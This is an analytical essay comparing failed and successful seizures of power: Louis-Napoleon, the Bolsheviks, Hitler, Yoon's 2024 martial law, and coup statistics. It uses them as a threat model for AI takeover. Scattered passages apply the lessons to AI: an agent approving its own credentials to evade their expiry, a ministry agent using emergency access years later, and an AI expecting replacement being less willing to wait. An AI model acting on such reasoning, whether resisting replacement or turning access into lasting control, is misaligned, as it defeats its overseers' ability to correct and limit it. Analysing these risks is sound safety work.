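Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, the Bolsheviks and Adolf Hitler each failed to take power and later succeeded. Their followings, resources and offices also changed between attempts. In the tables below, members, armed men and experience count as capability, while offices, legal powers and control of troops count as standing affordances. War, depression and divided government are part of the state of the world.

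Chance alone can produce a failure followed by a success. Suppose every attempt has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, whenever it takes place. Among actors willing to try up to three times, 29 per cent would fail at least once and then succeed, even though nothing had changed between attempts. Historians write much more about actors like these than about the 51 per cent who would fail every time.

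### Louis-Napoleon in 1836, 1840 and 1851

Louis-Napoleon, a nephew of Napoleon I, first tried to take power in France on 30 October 1836, when he was 28. He had recruited the colonel of an artillery regiment in Strasbourg, and he expected the rest of the garrison to join them, as much of the French army had joined his uncle in 1815. Instead, infantrymen arrested him the same morning. The government of King Louis-Philippe put him on a ship to America.

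In August 1840 Louis-Napoleon crossed from England to Boulogne with between 50 and 60 men and failed to win over the garrison. This was arguably a better moment than 1836. The French government had just announced that it would bring Napoleon's remains home from St Helena, and a dispute with the other great powers over Egypt had led to talk of war. But Louis-Napoleon commanded no troops in France. A court sentenced him to life in prison, and he escaped in 1846.

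A revolution overthrew the king in February 1848. Louis-Napoleon had no part in it, but he won the new republic's presidential election that December with 5.4 million votes, 74 per cent of the total. He could now appoint ministers, police chiefs and generals.

| | 1836 and 1840 | December 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One regiment in 1836, 50 to 60 men in 1840; no experience of government | Millions of voters; two failed attempts and three years in government to learn from |
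| Standing affordances | No office; in 1836, a colonel's command of his regiment | The presidency, the police, and an army with about 30,000 men on the streets of Paris |
| State of the world | A fairly stable monarchy, with a war scare in 1840 | President and parliament deadlocked; property owners afraid of a left-wing victory in 1852 |

The constitution did not allow a president to serve two terms in a row, so Louis-Napoleon had to leave office in May 1852. In July 1851 parliament voted 446 to 278 to change this rule, short of the three-quarters majority required. He then gave allies control of the war ministry and the Paris police. Before dawn on 2 December, police arrested his leading opponents at home while soldiers occupied the parliament building. Troops killed several hundred people in Paris over the next few days, and the authorities arrested more than 26,000 across the country.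 Later that month, 92 per cent of voters approved his new powers in a referendum for which the government printed only "yes" ballots. He became emperor a year later.

The exact date of Louis-Napoleon's coup probably mattered little, and any week in the last few months of 1851 might have worked as well. He chose the anniversary of his uncle's coronation and of the victory at Austerlitz. He had considered acting in September, but his future war minister wanted to wait until the deputies were back in Paris, where the police could find them.

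The end date of Louis-Napoleon's term mattered more. An end date on an agent's credentials can stop emergency access from becoming permanent, but this one gave him a reason to act while he still controlled the army. Parliament could have reduced the danger by taking some of that control away first. In November 1851 it considered a bill confirming its right to call out troops for its own protection. Many left-wing deputies distrusted the royalist majority more than they distrusted the president, and they helped defeat the bill.

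### The Bolsheviks in July and October 1917

After the tsar fell in March 1917, a Provisional Government shared power uneasily with the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies in the capital. The Bolsheviks, a revolutionary party led by Vladimir Lenin, wanted the soviets to take all power. Dates here follow the Western calendar, which was 13 days ahead of Russia's, so the October Revolution falls on 7 November.

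During the July Days, from 16 to 20 July, as many as 500,000 people demonstrated in Petrograd, many of them armed. The moment looked promising because a Russian offensive against Austria-Hungary and Germany was failing and several ministers had just resigned. But the moderate socialists who led the Soviet refused the crowds' demand that they take power. The Bolshevik leaders hesitated, joined the demonstrations and then called them off. The government accused Lenin of working for Germany and brought in loyal troops. Lenin went into hiding, and police arrested Leon Trotsky, who was about to join the party.

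Historians disagree about whether the Bolsheviks were trying to take power in July. If they were not, the comparison is between a demonstration that got out of hand and the planned seizure of power in the autumn, and the difference in aims explains part of the difference in outcome.

| | July 1917 | November 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Roughly 200,000 party members; 4,000 to 5,000 Red Guards, the workers' militia | Perhaps 350,000 members; 20,000 to 30,000 Red Guards and 10,000 sailors |
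| Standing affordances | A minority in the Petrograd Soviet; no authority over the garrison as a whole | A majority in the Soviet; a committee with representatives in most garrison units |
| State of the world | War, a failing offensive and a cabinet crisis | War, further defeats and a government with few reliable troops |

The membership figures are rough estimates, but the party's armed strength and its position in the Soviet clearly changed more than conditions in Russia did. The country was losing the war and had a divided government in both months.

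#### Kornilov's attempt

The main event between July and November was General Lavr Kornilov's failure in September. As commander-in-chief of the Russian army, Kornilov had far more formal authority over soldiers than the Bolsheviks ever had that year. When Prime Minister Alexander Kerensky dismissed him, he refused to go, and cavalry he had sent towards Petrograd kept advancing. The advance collapsed within four days because railway workers blocked the trains and delegates from the city persuaded the soldiers not to fight.

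Kornilov may not have intended a coup. A former minister who carried messages between him and Kerensky misrepresented each to the other, and Kornilov seems to have believed that Kerensky wanted him to send troops to the capital to put down a Bolshevik rising. Whatever he intended, the episode shows how much formal and effective access can differ. He was authorised to command the army, but his orders had little effect once railway workers and ordinary soldiers stopped obeying them.

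Kerensky had asked the Soviet for help against Kornilov. Workers received rifles, the authorities released imprisoned Bolsheviks, and within days the party won its first majority in the Petrograd Soviet. Trotsky became the Soviet's chairman in October. The Soviet then formed a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to defend the city, and the committee sent representatives to the garrison. In early November it told soldiers to ignore any order it had not countersigned. Kornilov's attempt ended within days, but the Bolsheviks still had the guns and the majority eight weeks later.

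When the government closed Bolshevik newspapers on 6 November, the committee could call its response defence. Its forces took the bridges, railway stations and telephone exchange, then the Winter Palace, where ministers were meeting. The government had 500 to 1,000 volunteer soldiers and about 1,000 members of a women's battalion to defend it. Most of the garrison stayed out of the fighting.

#### Lenin or the date

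Some historians, including Orlando Figes, think the revolution would probably not have happened without Lenin's intervention. Trotsky, who was not a neutral witness, wrote in his diary in 1935 that it would have happened without Trotsky himself but not without Lenin. The party's leadership was divided. On 23 October its Central Committee voted 10 to 2 to prepare an armed rising, after Lenin had returned in disguise to argue for it. The two opponents, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, wanted to rely on elections.

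Alexander Rabinowitch gives more credit to the party's other leaders, who knew the mood in the factories and barracks. Lenin had demanded an uprising as early as September, and the Central Committee was so alarmed that it voted to keep only one copy of his letters. In Rabinowitch's view, Lenin was right to insist on acting but wanted to act too early, because many workers and soldiers would defend the soviets but would not have fought for the Bolsheviks alone. He argues that the uprising became feasible only after the government moved against the left.

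The Provisional Government would probably have fallen on almost any date that autumn, but single-party rule depended heavily on the Bolsheviks acting before a national congress of soviets could choose a replacement. The congress was due to open on 7 November, and most of its delegates favoured replacing the government. If the Bolsheviks had waited, the congress would probably have done so within days and set up a coalition of socialist parties. Because the fighting had already begun, most of the moderate socialists walked out in protest, which left the Bolsheviks in control.

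Lenin insisted on seizing power before the congress met, so his role and the date are not really competing explanations. His urgency made sense for the Bolsheviks, who won only about a quarter of the vote in the national election that began on 25 November. They closed the elected assembly after one session.

### Hitler in 1923 and 1933–34

On 8 November 1923 Hitler's stormtroopers surrounded a Munich beer hall where Bavaria's leaders were holding a meeting. Hitler forced the leaders at gunpoint to promise to support a march on Berlin, but they withdrew their support as soon as he let them go. The next day he led about 2,000 men through the city until police opened fire. Four policemen and more than a dozen of Hitler's followers died. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, and he served less than nine months after the verdict.

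| | November 1923 | January 1933 to August 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | About 55,000 party members; about 2,000 marchers; no seats in the national parliament | About 850,000 members and more than 400,000 stormtroopers in January 1933; 196 seats in parliament |
| Standing affordances | No office; short-lived promises from Bavarian leaders | The chancellorship, the Prussian police, emergency powers, the power to make laws and finally command of the army |
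| State of the world | Hyperinflation, French troops in the Ruhr and a dispute between Bavaria and Berlin | Depression, about six million unemployed and no stable majority in parliament |

The crisis of 1923 was arguably as severe as the one in 1933. A dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks that November, and the government had recently faced separatists in the Rhineland and a communist rising in Hamburg. The crisis alone was not enough for Hitler to take power, because the Bavarian police and army obeyed their own commanders and he had no legal authority over either.

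Hitler concluded that he had to gain office legally before he could destroy the republic. This did not work until the depression. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, then slipped to 33.1 per cent in November. The party was also short of money, so its best moment may already have passed when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Conservative politicians had persuaded Hindenburg that they could control Hitler, because Nazis would hold only three cabinet posts. One of the three, Hermann Göring, took charge of the Prussian police and enrolled tens of thousands of police auxiliaries. Most came from the Nazis' own paramilitary forces, including many stormtroopers, whose private army the police had been able to fight until then.

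#### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act

A fire gutted the Reichstag, the German parliament building, on the night of 27 February 1933. Police arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene. Most historians believe he acted alone, though some suspect the Nazis of helping him. If the Nazis did help, they partly created their own opening, and the emergency counts towards their capability and access.

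The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under the constitution's emergency article. The decree suspended personal liberty, freedom of speech and assembly, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and protections for homes and property. It also let the national government take over the powers of any German state that failed to restore order. Police arrested thousands of communists in the following weeks. The Nazis used the decree in March to take control of states that other parties governed, including Bavaria.

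The decree applied "until further notice". Parliament could demand its repeal, but in the election of 5 March the Nazis and their nationalist allies won 340 of the 647 seats. From then on, most of the people who could withdraw the emergency powers benefited from them, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

The Enabling Act of 23 March let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. It needed two thirds of the votes cast, with two thirds of all deputies present. It passed by 444 to 94 while stormtroopers crowded the building. All 81 communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent.

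The government's emergency powers and its agreement with the Centre Party, a Catholic party that provided 72 of the votes in favour, each made up for a possible failure of the other:

| How the deputies vote | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they did | 444 | 94 | 83% | Passes |
| The 107 missing deputies attend and vote against | 444 | 201 | 69% | Passes |
| The Centre Party votes against | 372 | 166 | 69% | Passes |
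| Both | 372 | 273 | 58% | Fails |

The arrests did not remove enough deputies to decide the vote. But they frightened the remaining deputies, and the Centre Party might have voted differently if its members had felt safe.

Unlike the decree, the Enabling Act was set to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's. By then the Nazis were the only legal party, and their parliament renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943. An end date protects people only if someone independent decides whether to renew. An AI agent that managed the approval of its own credentials could get around their expiry date in the same way.

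Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler, and the army answered to Hindenburg. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had the leaders of the stormtroopers killed, which removed a rival the generals feared. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the presidency, and soldiers swore an oath to him personally. The seizure of power had taken 18 months from his appointment as chancellor. Its beginning depended heavily on the depression and a few conservative politicians, but most of the later steps depended on powers he already held.

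### Office before the seizure of power

Louis-Napoleon and Hitler both held high office before they completed their seizures of power, and both owed that office to an upheaval. The revolution of 1848 created the presidency that Louis-Napoleon won, and the depression gave Hitler the votes that made him a plausible chancellor. Timing and lasting access therefore changed together, so comparing each man's earlier and later attempts can't separate their effects. If an actor's chance of success rose from 2 to 80 per cent, office might have multiplied it by 20 and the crisis by 2, or the reverse.

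The pairs show that a crisis was not enough for actors who had no hold on the state. Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, came closer to taking power than Hitler did in 1923. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin for him, and the government fled. But senior civil servants refused his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. He controlled the streets but held no recognised office, so officials could treat his orders as those of a private citizen. In 1933 most officials obeyed Hitler because he was the lawful chancellor.

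Without the revolution of 1848, Louis-Napoleon would probably have remained an exile. He staged his coup in December 1851, when France was in a political deadlock but not in a war or a revolution, so the coup taken alone looks like a success for lasting access. He is the closest historical match for the ministry agent that gets its credentials during a collapse and uses them years later.

### South Korea's martial law in 2024

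Studies of successful seizures leave out leaders who had the necessary powers and still failed. South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He was commander-in-chief, and the constitution allowed him to declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the measure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The vote was 190 to 0. Martial law lasted about six hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*.

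Parts of the state had begun to carry out Yoon's plan. The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, told the head of the prison service to check how many people the prisons could hold, and he had the official in charge of travel bans called in to work. An appeals court found that he had played a key role in an insurrection by giving these orders, and cut his sentence from 25 years to nine, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026). Yoon was able to use his access to the ministries, but he failed because he could not keep lawmakers out of their building, and because the constitution obliged him to lift martial law once a majority of them demanded it.

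South Korea had no war or disaster to justify Yoon's declaration of martial law. The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case* reports that the Seoul High Court found he had sent drones towards Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, in October 2024 to provoke the North and create the conditions for martial law. Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to balloons that carried rubbish across the border. If the court is right, Yoon himself thought his powers were not enough without a crisis.

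Yoon's failure is some evidence that standing powers need the right moment, but poor execution could also explain it. Louis-Napoleon's police had arrested the most dangerous opponents before anyone in Paris read his proclamation. Yoon announced martial law on live television while most lawmakers were free, and they had more than two hours to reach parliament. Many of his soldiers were also reluctant to use force, whereas in 1851 soldiers arrested the more than 200 deputies who had met in a Paris town hall and voted to remove Louis-Napoleon. An attack by North Korea might have made Yoon's soldiers more obedient and left fewer lawmakers willing to oppose him, but he would still have announced the plan before securing the parliament building.

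The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on his appeal in January 2027. The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his security service to resist arrest. In December 2026, the High Court reduced his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23, and he plans to appeal that sentence too.

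Placing the main cases side by side suggests that access and crisis work best together:

| | No high office or established command | High office or established command |
|---|---|---|
| No major crisis | Louis-Napoleon in 1836: failed | Yoon in 2024: failed |
| Major crisis | Kapp in 1920, Hitler in 1923, the Bolsheviks in July 1917: failed | Hitler in 1933–34, the Bolsheviks in November 1917: succeeded; Kornilov in 1917: failed |

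The Bolsheviks' authority over the garrison in November was new and disputed, so their place in the right-hand column is debatable. Louis-Napoleon's success in 1851 is even harder to place. It fits the pattern if a political deadlock counts as a major crisis. Otherwise, it shows that a president could succeed without one. Determining how often each combination succeeds requires statistics on hundreds of coups, not just a handful of well-known cases.

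### Openings that nobody used

An actor with both access and a favourable moment may still do nothing. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states attack when they have a military advantage. American strategists feared at the time that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike.

In Lebow's cases, leaders often did not attack when they had the advantage. Germany was stronger than Russia from 1905, when Russia had just lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but did not attack in the years that followed. The United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union in the early Cold War and did not use it. Lebow suggested that leaders cared about how much they would lose in a war, not only whether they would win it, and that they did not want to be personally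 responsible for starting one. In Carlsmith's terms, their inhibitions could outweigh a good chance of success.

This is a useful correction to arguments that assume an actor with an opening will try to use it. But the leaders in Lebow's cases already governed powerful countries and had a lot to lose. A conspirator in exile, or an AI system that expected its operators to replace it, might be much less willing to wait.

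Germany's restraint also ended in 1914. In July, its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that Germany would never again have so good a chance, because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies. Japan's naval chief of staff used similar reasoning in September 1941, when he warned that Japan was growing weaker while its enemies grew stronger. Germany had not attacked while its advantage seemed likely to last, but the prospect of losing it helped persuade its leaders to risk war. Louis-Napoleon, with five months left in office, and Lenin, with the congress about to meet, were under the same kind of pressure, much like the insecure actor in the waiting model. The date of an attempt may therefore be better evidence of the actor's fears than of its chances of success, as Germany and Japan both lost the wars they entered.

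Georges Boulanger, a popular French general who had been minister of war, let a domestic opening pass. On 27 January 1889 he won a parliamentary election in Paris by a large margin, and some of his supporters urged him to march on the presidential palace that night. He refused, apparently because he expected to win power at the next general election. The government prepared to put him on trial, and in April he fled to Belgium. Nobody knows whether a march would have succeeded, so his case can't be counted as a missed success. A list of coup attempts would leave him out because he never made one.

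## Statistics on coups and emergency powers

Most armies have the weapons, organisation and inside access to overthrow their government at any time, but few ever try. Finer (1962), in *The Man on Horseback*, thought this restraint harder to explain than the coups. He divided the causes of military intervention into *disposition*, the motives and mood that make officers want to intervene, and *opportunity*, the outside conditions that give them a good chance of success. Officers may want to protect what they see as the national interest, the army's own interests or their careers, and a humiliation such as a lost war can turn those motives into anger.

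In Finer's account, opportunities for military intervention arise when the government depends on the army more than usual, or when the public admires the army and despises the politicians. Governments become dependent during wars, when violent rival movements are so evenly matched that no cabinet can survive without troops, and when an unpopular minority rules by force. Minority rule can last for decades, so it is a lasting condition that permits a coup rather than a window for one. In Iraq, a narrow group of landowners and politicians had long relied on the army to hold down a hostile population. In July 1958 the prime minister, Nuri es-Said, ordered troops to march through Baghdad on their way to Jordan. Their officers had been conspiring for three years and had held their commands for some time, but only the march brought their units into the city. The conspirators seized the capital,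 and the prime minister, the regent and the king all died.

Finer expects the military to intervene when it has both the disposition and the opportunity. If it has only the opportunity, it may not act. General Mahmud, for example, became prime minister of Iraq in 1952 to restore order but resigned two months later because he had no political ambitions. Disposition without opportunity leads to failed risings, such as the one General José Sanjurjo led in Spain in 1932, knowing he would lose but feeling bound in honour to try. Finer puts the Kapp putsch of 1920 in the same class, although he also describes Germany from 1918 to 1924 as being in open crisis, which he counts as an opportunity. After a coup fails, it is easy to decide that there was never an opportunity. Statistical studies can avoid this mistake by applying the same definitions to successful coups, failed coups and years without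 an attempt.

### The record since 1950

The standard list of coups comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup much as above, but count only open attempts, not plots. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The first version listed 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. By 2024 the list had grown to 491 attempts and 245 successes, so the success rate has stayed close to half. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions to the data.

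These attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one for every 25 years of a country's existence. They are very unevenly distributed. Bolivia has had 23 and Mexico none. Haiti and Venezuela have had 13 each, but by this count nine of Haiti's succeeded and none of Venezuela's did. If every attempt had an even chance of succeeding, all 13 would fail about once in 8,000 times. Lasting differences between countries therefore seem to affect success as well as the number of attempts.

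The seven-day rule suits a study of how people seize power better than a study of how they keep it. A junta that falls on the eighth day counts as a success, just like Augusto Pinochet's in Chile, which lasted 17 years. The definition also leaves out sitting leaders who overthrow their own constitution, so Yoon's declaration of martial law doesn't count as a coup, and neither would Louis-Napoleon's seizure of power in 1851.

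### What makes attempts more likely

Finer thought domestic opportunities were most common where people had little attachment to civilian institutions, rather than arising at random. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, turned a similar idea into a measure. They distinguish the structural causes of coups, which change slowly, from triggers, which are short crises that set the date. They compare this to a heart attack, where high cholesterol raises the risk for years and a stressful event may determine the day.

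Their index of structural risk combines the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and whether the country has had a successful coup in the past ten years. They calculated it for 167 states between 1960 and 2000 and divided the results into four equal groups.

| Structural risk | Country-years | Coups and failed attempts | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,366 | 7 | One every 195 years |
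| Second quarter | 1,365 | 46 | One every 30 years |
| Third quarter | 1,363 | 76 | One every 18 years |
| Highest quarter | 1,369 | 198 | One every 7 years |

Attempts were thus about 28 times as frequent in the highest group as in the lowest. The index remained a strong predictor after Belkin and Schofer controlled for wealth, region, unrest, war and military rule. This is partly to be expected, because the index uses past coups to predict later ones. It is also odd to count a coup nine years ago as structure, since it could equally be the start of a long period in which the government is easier to overthrow.

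The index is much worse at predicting when a coup will happen. Used alone, with a cut-off that Belkin and Schofer chose for illustration, it identified 55 per cent of the years with a coup or attempt, but 87 per cent of the years it marked as dangerous had neither. Their fullest model identified 67 per cent, with false alarms in 78 per cent of the years it marked. Triggers could explain some of the remaining uncertainty, but so could chance or secret quarrels among officers. Belkin and Schofer could not test triggers properly. Nobody has comparable data on officers' grievances for every country, and records of protests often give only the year, so a protest against a coup can look like a cause of it.

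In *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 factors that might explain coups, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Earlier studies had proposed about a hundred causes, and a researcher can often make one cause look important by choosing which others to include. Gassebner and colleagues therefore ran more than three million regressions, each with a different combination of factors, and called a factor robust if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

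One set of regressions controlled for differences between world regions but still compared countries with one another. The other controlled for all permanent differences between countries, so it compared each country only with itself at other times. The second set is more useful for judging timing.

| Factor | Robust when comparing countries | Robust when comparing a country with itself |
|---|---|---|
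| Slow economic growth in the previous year | Yes | Yes |
| Government crises | Yes | Yes |
| Purges | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure property rights | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier coup | Yes | No |
| General strikes | Yes | No |
| Riots | No | Yes |
| Civil war | No | Yes |
| Anti-government demonstrations | No | No |
| Income per person | No | No |
| Democracy | No | No |
| Size, budget and structure of the military | No | No |

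Coup attempts are more common during temporary trouble, even within the same country. A government crisis adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an attempt in a given month. The average chance is below 1 per cent, so this raises the risk by more than half. A fall of ten percentage points in economic growth adds only about 0.1 points, although the direction fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which coups happen during recessions.

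These effects are far smaller than the 28-fold gap between Belkin and Schofer's highest and lowest groups, though the comparison is not quite fair because it sets the extremes of one scale against a single ordinary crisis. Most of the data on unrest also cover whole calendar years, so a purge in November can appear to predict a coup from March earlier that year, when the government was actually punishing the plotters. More precise dates might show stronger effects for some triggers and weaker ones for others. For now, the evidence suggests that lasting conditions determine which countries face coups, and that crises moderately change the odds from year to year.

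War does not fit Finer's account well. Gassebner and colleagues did not find that a recent war robustly predicts coups, and it made almost no difference in one of Belkin and Schofer's models. Piplani and Talmadge argue that prolonged wars between states reduce the risk of a coup. This may be because officers at the front are far from the capital and busy fighting a foreign enemy. A crisis that makes a government depend more on its soldiers can therefore also make it harder for them to act against it.

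Protests may help officers coordinate a coup. In Casper and Tyson's formal model (2014), members of the elite who want to remove a leader do not know how many others agree. A large protest shows all of them at once how unpopular the leader is, which helps them act together, and it helps more where the press is free to report it. They found support for the link with press freedom in data from many countries. Johnson and Thyne (2018) used monthly data from 1951 to 2005 and found that protests made coups more likely, especially protests near the capital. Demonstrations fail the robustness test in the table above, but Gassebner and colleagues used yearly counts for whole countries, which would obscure any effect that depends on the week and place of a protest.

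### What makes attempts succeed

A factor that makes coup attempts more likely does not necessarily make them more likely to succeed. Gassebner and colleagues cite evidence from Bell (2016) that democracy affects whether coups succeed but not whether they occur. Jonathan Powell, who helped compile the coup list, examined both attempts and outcomes in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'État* (2012) and concluded that the characteristics of the military matter more than economic conditions. For example, officers find it harder to coordinate in secret if a leader divides the armed forces into many separate bodies.

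This may be consistent with the finding that the structure of the military is not a robust predictor of attempts, because leaders divide their armies mainly where they fear a coup. In data on 124 countries from 1966 to 1986, Belkin and Schofer found that governments at higher structural risk of a coup relied more on rival forces to check one another. The most divided armies therefore tend to be in the countries in most danger, much as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't need it. Simply comparing countries could hide a protective effect of dividing the army.

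Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) compiles 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and sorts them by the plotters' position in the armed forces. Those at the top of the hierarchy succeeded about two thirds of the time. Middle-ranking officers, many of whom command the units that would do the fighting, succeeded about two fifths of the time, and junior officers and ordinary soldiers a little over a quarter.

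Singh explains the pattern as a coordination problem rather than a contest of firepower, which would favor the officers in direct command of battalions. Most officers in a coup care less about which side wins than about being on the winning side and avoiding a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters win if they can make everyone believe that their victory is already certain, because officers who believe this will side with them.

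Suppose ten colonels each command a battalion near the capital, and each will join a coup only if he thinks it has a better than even chance of succeeding. If they all put the chance at 45 per cent, nobody joins and the coup fails. But if a radio broadcast claiming that the army has taken control raises each colonel's estimate to 55 per cent, all ten join and the coup succeeds, although the plotters have no more soldiers than before. Private messages would work less well, because no colonel would know whether the others had received one.

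Singh interviewed participants in coups in Ghana, where Lieutenant Samuel Arthur came close to overthrowing the government in April 1967 with about 120 men. They captured the radio station and announced that they had taken power. The plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and the evening news on state television showed him standing on a tank and denouncing them. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

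In this account, standing position is so valuable because it lets its holder shape what other people expect. A chief of staff can call the regional commanders to a meeting, hear their objections and send orders that look routine. A lieutenant has to capture a radio station before he can reach the same people. He also depends more on a lucky moment, such as a mass protest or a president's trip abroad, which can align expectations without his effort. High rank can therefore partly replace good timing. If officials received their instructions through the agent in the ministry, it would be in the chief of staff's position and would not need to defeat anyone by force.

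The gap between the ranks is still only a factor of about two and a half, and rank may not explain all of it. Generals have comfortable lives to lose, so they may wait for better odds than angry sergeants would accept. If so, some of their apparent advantage comes from choosing better moments.

### Emergency powers

The coup list omits leaders who use an emergency to extend the powers they already have. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. Their 2021 version puts the figure at 75 per cent.

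Both figures are relative. If 4 in 100 democracies decline in an ordinary year, then 6 or 7 in 100 would decline in a year under emergency rule, and more than 90 would not. The result is a reason to worry about emergencies, but it does not show that temporary powers usually become permanent. It also does not measure whether the powers remain in force. A country can lose much of its democracy even if the emergency ends on time, or keep an emergency decree, as Germany did after 1933, long after its democracy has stopped declining.

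Turkey is one of the cases Lührmann and Rooney discuss. After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, it won a referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. When the emergency ended, parliament passed a law that kept some of its powers for another three years. The new presidency had no end date, so the government had turned the window after the failed coup into standing permissions.

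It is less clear that emergencies in general cause such declines. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. The war or unrest behind the declaration could damage democracy even if the government never used special powers. A president who already intended to weaken the courts might also look for a reason to declare an emergency, and the decline would then probably have happened without one, though perhaps more slowly.

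### How plotters' choices distort the figures

Presidents can often choose when to declare an emergency, and coup plotters nearly always choose when to strike. Most potential plotters don't act when the prospects look poor, so lists of coup attempts leave them out. This probably explains how coups can be so rare and yet succeed half the time. Officers who struck on a randomly chosen date would surely succeed much less often. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* accordingly treats an attempt as the product of a selection process.

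The same selection makes it hard to measure the effect of timing from success rates. Imagine 100 groups of plotters whose chances of success in a calm year are spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. A crisis doubles every group's chance. In either kind of year, a group acts only if its chance is above 40 per cent.

| | Calm year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of all 100 groups | 25% | 50% |
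| Groups that act | 20 | 60 |
| Successful coups | 9 | 42 |
| Success rate of the attempts | 45% | 70% |

The crisis doubles each group's chance of success, but the observed success rate is only about 1.6 times as high. The number of successful coups rises almost fivefold, mainly because three times as many groups act. A scholar who looked only at success rates would miss most of the effect. In an extreme case, where every group acted as soon as its chance reached exactly one half, attempts would succeed equally often in calm years and in crises, and timing would seem not to matter.

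Some plotters act at bad moments because they expect to be arrested soon and cannot wait for a crisis. A few, like Sanjurjo, act on principle. Their attempts offer some evidence of how coups fare when prospects are poor, but desperate plotters may also be less capable than patient ones. If so, the figures overstate the effect of timing, as in the earlier example of strong actors who wait for windows. The direction of the bias therefore depends on why plotters act when they do, which the coup list does not record.

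Researchers can recover some of the missing attempts. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, has a separate dataset that includes conspiracies the authorities stopped in time. But governments sometimes invent plots to justify arresting their opponents, and no archive records the officers who considered a coup and decided against it. Statistical models can also estimate the decision to attempt a coup together with its outcome. To work well, they usually need a factor that makes people more likely to try without making them more likely to succeed. Such factors are scarce because a sensible plotter's decision depends largely on the chance of success, a difficulty that does not arise with events nobody chose.

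## Natural experiments with shocks and leaders' deaths

When a drought weakens a government, the opposition gets an opening by luck. Researchers can therefore compare dry years with normal ones without worrying that the best-prepared groups picked the dry ones. Economists call this a natural experiment because chance assigns the opening, much as a coin toss decides which patients in a trial receive a drug.

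If crises also arrived at random, a researcher could measure their total effect on the 100 hypothetical groups of plotters by counting successful coups instead of comparing success rates. But the researcher could not tell from the count how much of the increase came from better odds and how much from extra attempts. To explain why an event mattered, a researcher must also know every way it could have affected the outcome, which is harder than showing that its timing was random.

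### Rainfall and democratic change in Africa

A dry year in a farming country lowers incomes, but usually only until the rains return. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011), Brückner and Ciccone used these temporary losses to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that people without the vote can win it when a recession briefly gives them less to lose by revolting. Their data cover 955 country-years in sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. They compared each country's rainfall with its own normal level and trend, and controlled for anything that affected the whole region in the same year, such as the end of the Cold War.

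| Effect of 10 per cent less rain | All countries | More agricultural half | Less agricultural half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, same year | Down 0.8% | Down 1.3% | Down 0.3%, not significant |
| Chance of a transition to democracy, about a year later | Up 1.3 points | Up 2.1 points | Up 0.8 points, not significant |

In an average year, a country without democracy had a 3.6 per cent chance of becoming democratic, and 10 per cent less rain raised that chance by about a third. Madagascar and Mali, for example, moved to free elections in the early 1990s after droughts. The effect seems stronger in the half of the sample where farming matters more, as the theory predicts, but the difference between the halves is well within the margin of error.

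If rain affects politics only through income, these figures imply that a temporary recession raises the chance of a transition by 23.5 percentage points. A simple comparison of incomes and transitions shows almost no relationship. Brückner and Ciccone suggest that this is partly because African income figures are unreliable and partly because many income changes are permanent, which, according to the theory, gives the poor less need to demand the vote.

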